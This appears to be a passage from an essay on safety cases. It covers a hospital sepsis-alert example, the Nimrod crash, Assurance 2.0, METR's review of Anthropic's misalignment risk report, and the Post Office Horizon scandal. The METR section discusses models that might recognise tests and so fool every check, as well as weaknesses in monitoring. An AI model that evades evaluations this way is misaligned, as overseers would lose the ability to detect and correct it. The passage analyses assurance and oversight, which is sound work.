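| Autonomy | Alerts respect a patient's refusal of treatment | The refusal appeared on the alert in all 50 test records | Some refusals exist only on paper |
| Justice | The software catches sepsis almost as often in patients who need an interpreter, at most three points less | Detection rates for both groups | The group is small |
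| Transparency | Staff and patients can find out what the software does and where it is weak | A one-page summary in several languages | The vendor keeps the design secret |

The fairness claim is the hardest to support. Suppose that over the eleven months of trials the software caught 88 of 110 patients who needed an interpreter (80%) and 812 of 990 others (82%). The two-point gap is within the three-point limit, but its 95% interval runs from about six points in the interpreter group's favour to ten points against it. The vendor would probably report "no significant difference", which would be true, but a trial this size would miss a real ten-point gap about two times in five. If the true gap is two points, the hospital would need about 40 years of patients to show with 95% confidence that it is below three, while thirty similar hospitals pooling their data would need 16 months.

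The hospital can't wait 40 years, and it shouldn't record the claim as true. It could record it as unproven and consider what would happen if the gap is really ten points. Even then, as long as nurses continue their routine checks, patients who need an interpreter would lose nothing, though they would gain less than everyone else. The second row of the table could therefore hold even if the fourth failed.

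One of these patients would have good grounds for a reasonable objection if the hospital could have closed the gap cheaply and chose not to. An extra round of nursing checks for this group might be enough, and the hospital could then make its fairness claim about the whole service instead of the software alone. People will disagree about what is reasonable, and the template can't resolve that. Porter and colleagues say that nobody should work through the template mechanically, and they want the people affected to help write and check each case. At this hospital, former patients who needed an interpreter should therefore see the figures above, including the ten points.

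### Nimrod, an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished about 18 months earlier. According to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

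Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He concluded that it had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, his main explanation was that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork, so BAE Systems could leave about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" without anyone stopping the process.

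Thirty years of flying is evidence that should not be ignored. But the RAF added equipment for mid-air refuelling only in 1982, so part of that record came from before the aircraft could refuel in mid-air, as XV230 had just done. The fleet was also getting older. An AI supplier who points to millions of past uses is also arguing from a track record, and a buyer can ask how many of those uses involved the current version and conditions like the buyer's own.

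Haddon-Cave thought many of the ministry's other safety cases had similar faults, beginning with "bureaucratic length". In a later speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), he recalled that the outsourced Nimrod case had produced a great deal of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it clearly was not. In another speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated his advice to discourage PowerPoint, which leads an audience to watch rather than think.

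A reviewer with one afternoon can look for signs like these:

| Warning sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Someone fixed the launch date before anyone wrote the case | What result would have delayed the launch? |
| Hazards remain open or unclassified | How many, and who accepted each one? |
| Every result in the case is favourable | Which tests did the system fail? |
| Nobody who works with the system contributed | Which nurse read this, and what did she change? |
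| The case changed nothing | Which part of the design or the ward rules is different because of it? |
| The case describes an older version | Which results come from the version now in use? |

I would be wrong to treat any one of these as proof of a bad case.

A small project may have no open hazards because it has few hazards, and a good design may go through its safety case unchanged. But several such signs together suggest that the writers knew their conclusion before they started. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, as saying that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk". It also puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million.

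### Confirmation bias, and one reply to it

Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases can be flawed even when they are carefully written, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and will usually find some. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards. They offer a stricter method, called Assurance 2.0, in response.

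The method lets anyone attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim, piece of evidence or step of reasoning in the case. Before the case is finished, the writers must refute each defeater with a separate argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the writers dealt with it. Bloomfield and Rushby also see a role for counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

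Each step of reasoning must also leave no gap. Showing that the software is safe in the emergency department and on the wards doesn't show that it is safe throughout the hospital, because intensive care may use it too. The writers must also claim that nobody uses it anywhere else, and somebody has to check that claim.

Evidence gets similar treatment. The writers separate what they measured ("88 of 110 patients") from what they want to conclude ("it works about as well for this group"), and have to justify the move from one to the other. They also ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the medical director thinks there is a 50% chance that the software treats both groups fairly, and considers two pieces of evidence:

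| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if fair | Chance of seeing it if unfair | New probability that it is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nurse has complained | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| It passed a large trial designed to find a gap | 80% | 5% | 94% |

The first piece of evidence adds almost nothing, because it would be almost as likely if the software were unfair, given that missed patients are spread over many wards and months. Such evidence is tempting to include because it fits the claim very well, and a case could contain a hundred pages of it.

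Under Assurance 2.0's very strict standard, assessors can accept a conclusion only if they cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. Whether a conclusion meets this standard depends heavily on who the assessors are. The Nimrod team might have met it, because people who are sure an aircraft is safe can easily fail to think of anything that would change their minds. The method therefore needs assessors who would be pleased to find a fault and whose employer will not punish them for finding one.

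For opaque software, the standard may also be too high to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, for AI tests, engineers lack theories for getting from "something measured to something useful". Engineers who apply their method honestly will often conclude that nobody has shown the system to be safe enough. That conclusion is still helpful if it leads the hospital back to its guard and its nursing checks, whose reliability people can judge with better evidence.

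### METR's review of Anthropic

AI companies have started to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic sets out eight main claims, with sub-claims and a list of limitations. The whole report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

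Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment across many situations that Anthropic has failed to notice. Its four supporting claims concern its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training it actually used, and its tests of the finished models. None of the four is stronger than "unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. If the checks were independent, all four would miss it one time in 16. If the model could recognise tests and so fool every check, the figure would be closer to one in two. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

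METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

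The reasons for judging a model safe matter as much as the conclusion. The argument that a model is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe becomes weaker with each more capable model, but an argument based on good safeguards could still apply, at least in part, to the next model.

METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions.

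METR got much more access for its next assessment, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers could see less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and give its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because of the redactions, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

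Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks trust in METR is misplaced. He points out that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. However, METR disclosed the ties itself and has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February report, and that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR therefore seems willing to find fault, but Gyges's point about authority still stands because METR can't stop a release.

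Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem that a more powerful auditor would also face. AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

### Who has to prove it: the Horizon scandal

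A safety case requires the people who want to use a system to show that it is safe enough. English criminal courts instead left defendants to produce evidence that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, was unreliable. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, although many of the missing sums had never existed.

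Until 1999, anyone using computer records as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was impractical and that most computer errors were obvious or came from mistakes in the data. Courts in England and Wales then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't.

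A branch manager had almost no way to produce that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of known faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for Horizon data before her trial in 2010 but did not get much of it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2019, a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust".

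Software can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 14 managers a year also steal money, about half of the unexplained shortfalls involve innocent managers, even though the accounts are correct 99.99% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why general reliability is weak evidence against a particular person. The same problem arises when a benefits office accuses families on the basis of a risk score.

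Restoring the old rule might not have saved Misra. Courts had allowed people with no technical knowledge to vouch for a computer, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution at her trial. A group of lawyers and computer scientists that includes Bev Littlewood has suggested a more practical rule. Whoever relies on the computer would first hand over its records of known faults, changes and security problems. If the records gave reason for doubt, that party would have to show that the faults did not affect the case.

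Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by law in 2024 but left the presumption in place. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it in criminal cases, while suggesting that any new rule should exclude simpler material, such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The call for evidence did not change the law. It is hard to write a rule that isn't so broad that every speeding case needs a software expert. Opaque AI should be subject to the stricter rule, since even its makers often can't explain a particular output.

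### What the rules demand

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logs and human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets public benefits and many AI-based medical devices. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits decisions and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices, but in 2026 EU lawmakers moved to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

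These duties would produce most of the evidence a safety case needs, but not the argument that the evidence shows the system is safe. The word "appropriate" also does not specify how many failures are acceptable. For many high-risk uses outside regulated products, the supplier assesses its own compliance. A buyer should therefore make its own safety case, using the supplier's documents as evidence.

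International rules for automated driving come closer to requiring the argument itself. Since 2021, UN Regulation 157 has covered cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers must show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the approval authority tests the car and audits how they manage safety. In January 2026, UN vehicle experts approved broader draft rules that would require manufacturers to present a safety case and keep reporting on cars in service. Waymo's school-bus repair illustrates why one-time approval is not enough.

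Some outside checks on the most advanced AI models rest on voluntary promises. Gyges quotes a September 2026 passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every company developing such models give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. They would still lack the settled methods and standard claims that Cotra finds missing. The value of their work will depend on who can choose and dismiss them, what they may publish, and whether a bad finding delays anything.

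### When the evidence falls short

An engineer who finds a gap in the evidence usually has options besides approving or rejecting the system. The hospital could use the software only on the adult wards, keep it out of intensive care, and treat it as a second opinion beside the nurses' own rule. It could also postpone the decision while it runs a joint study with other hospitals, or switch to a simple points score that people can read. Each option changes the top claim to one that the evidence can support.

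Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the harm could be undone. A wrong decision to try the alerts on two wards would show up in the weekly figures, and staff could turn the alerts off in a minute. A wrong decision to lay off night nurses because the software monitors patients would take much longer to reverse. The hospital needs far stronger evidence for the second decision than for the first, although both concern the same software.

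Sometimes a manager wants someone to sign a claim that the evidence doesn't support. Members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, agree under its code to report signs of risk that might lead to harm and to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. The code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life, they must tell their employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

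The engineer should begin with a short memo that names the claim, the missing evidence, the harm that could follow and what would close the gap. A specific objection, such as "we have 110 patients and would need several thousand to claim this, so I can sign for the adult wards with extra checks but not for the fairness claim", is harder to overrule than "I'm not comfortable with this". If the manager still goes ahead, the engineer can ask for that decision in writing, attach the objection to the safety case as an open doubt, and decline to sign.

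Going to a regulator is a much bigger step. It can end people's careers, and the law protects them only in some circumstances, so they should get independent legal advice first if there is time. An engineer may also be wrong or unaware of evidence that others have seen. But if people could die, and those in charge have read the objection and can't answer it, keeping quiet leaves patients exposed to a risk that nobody has told them about.
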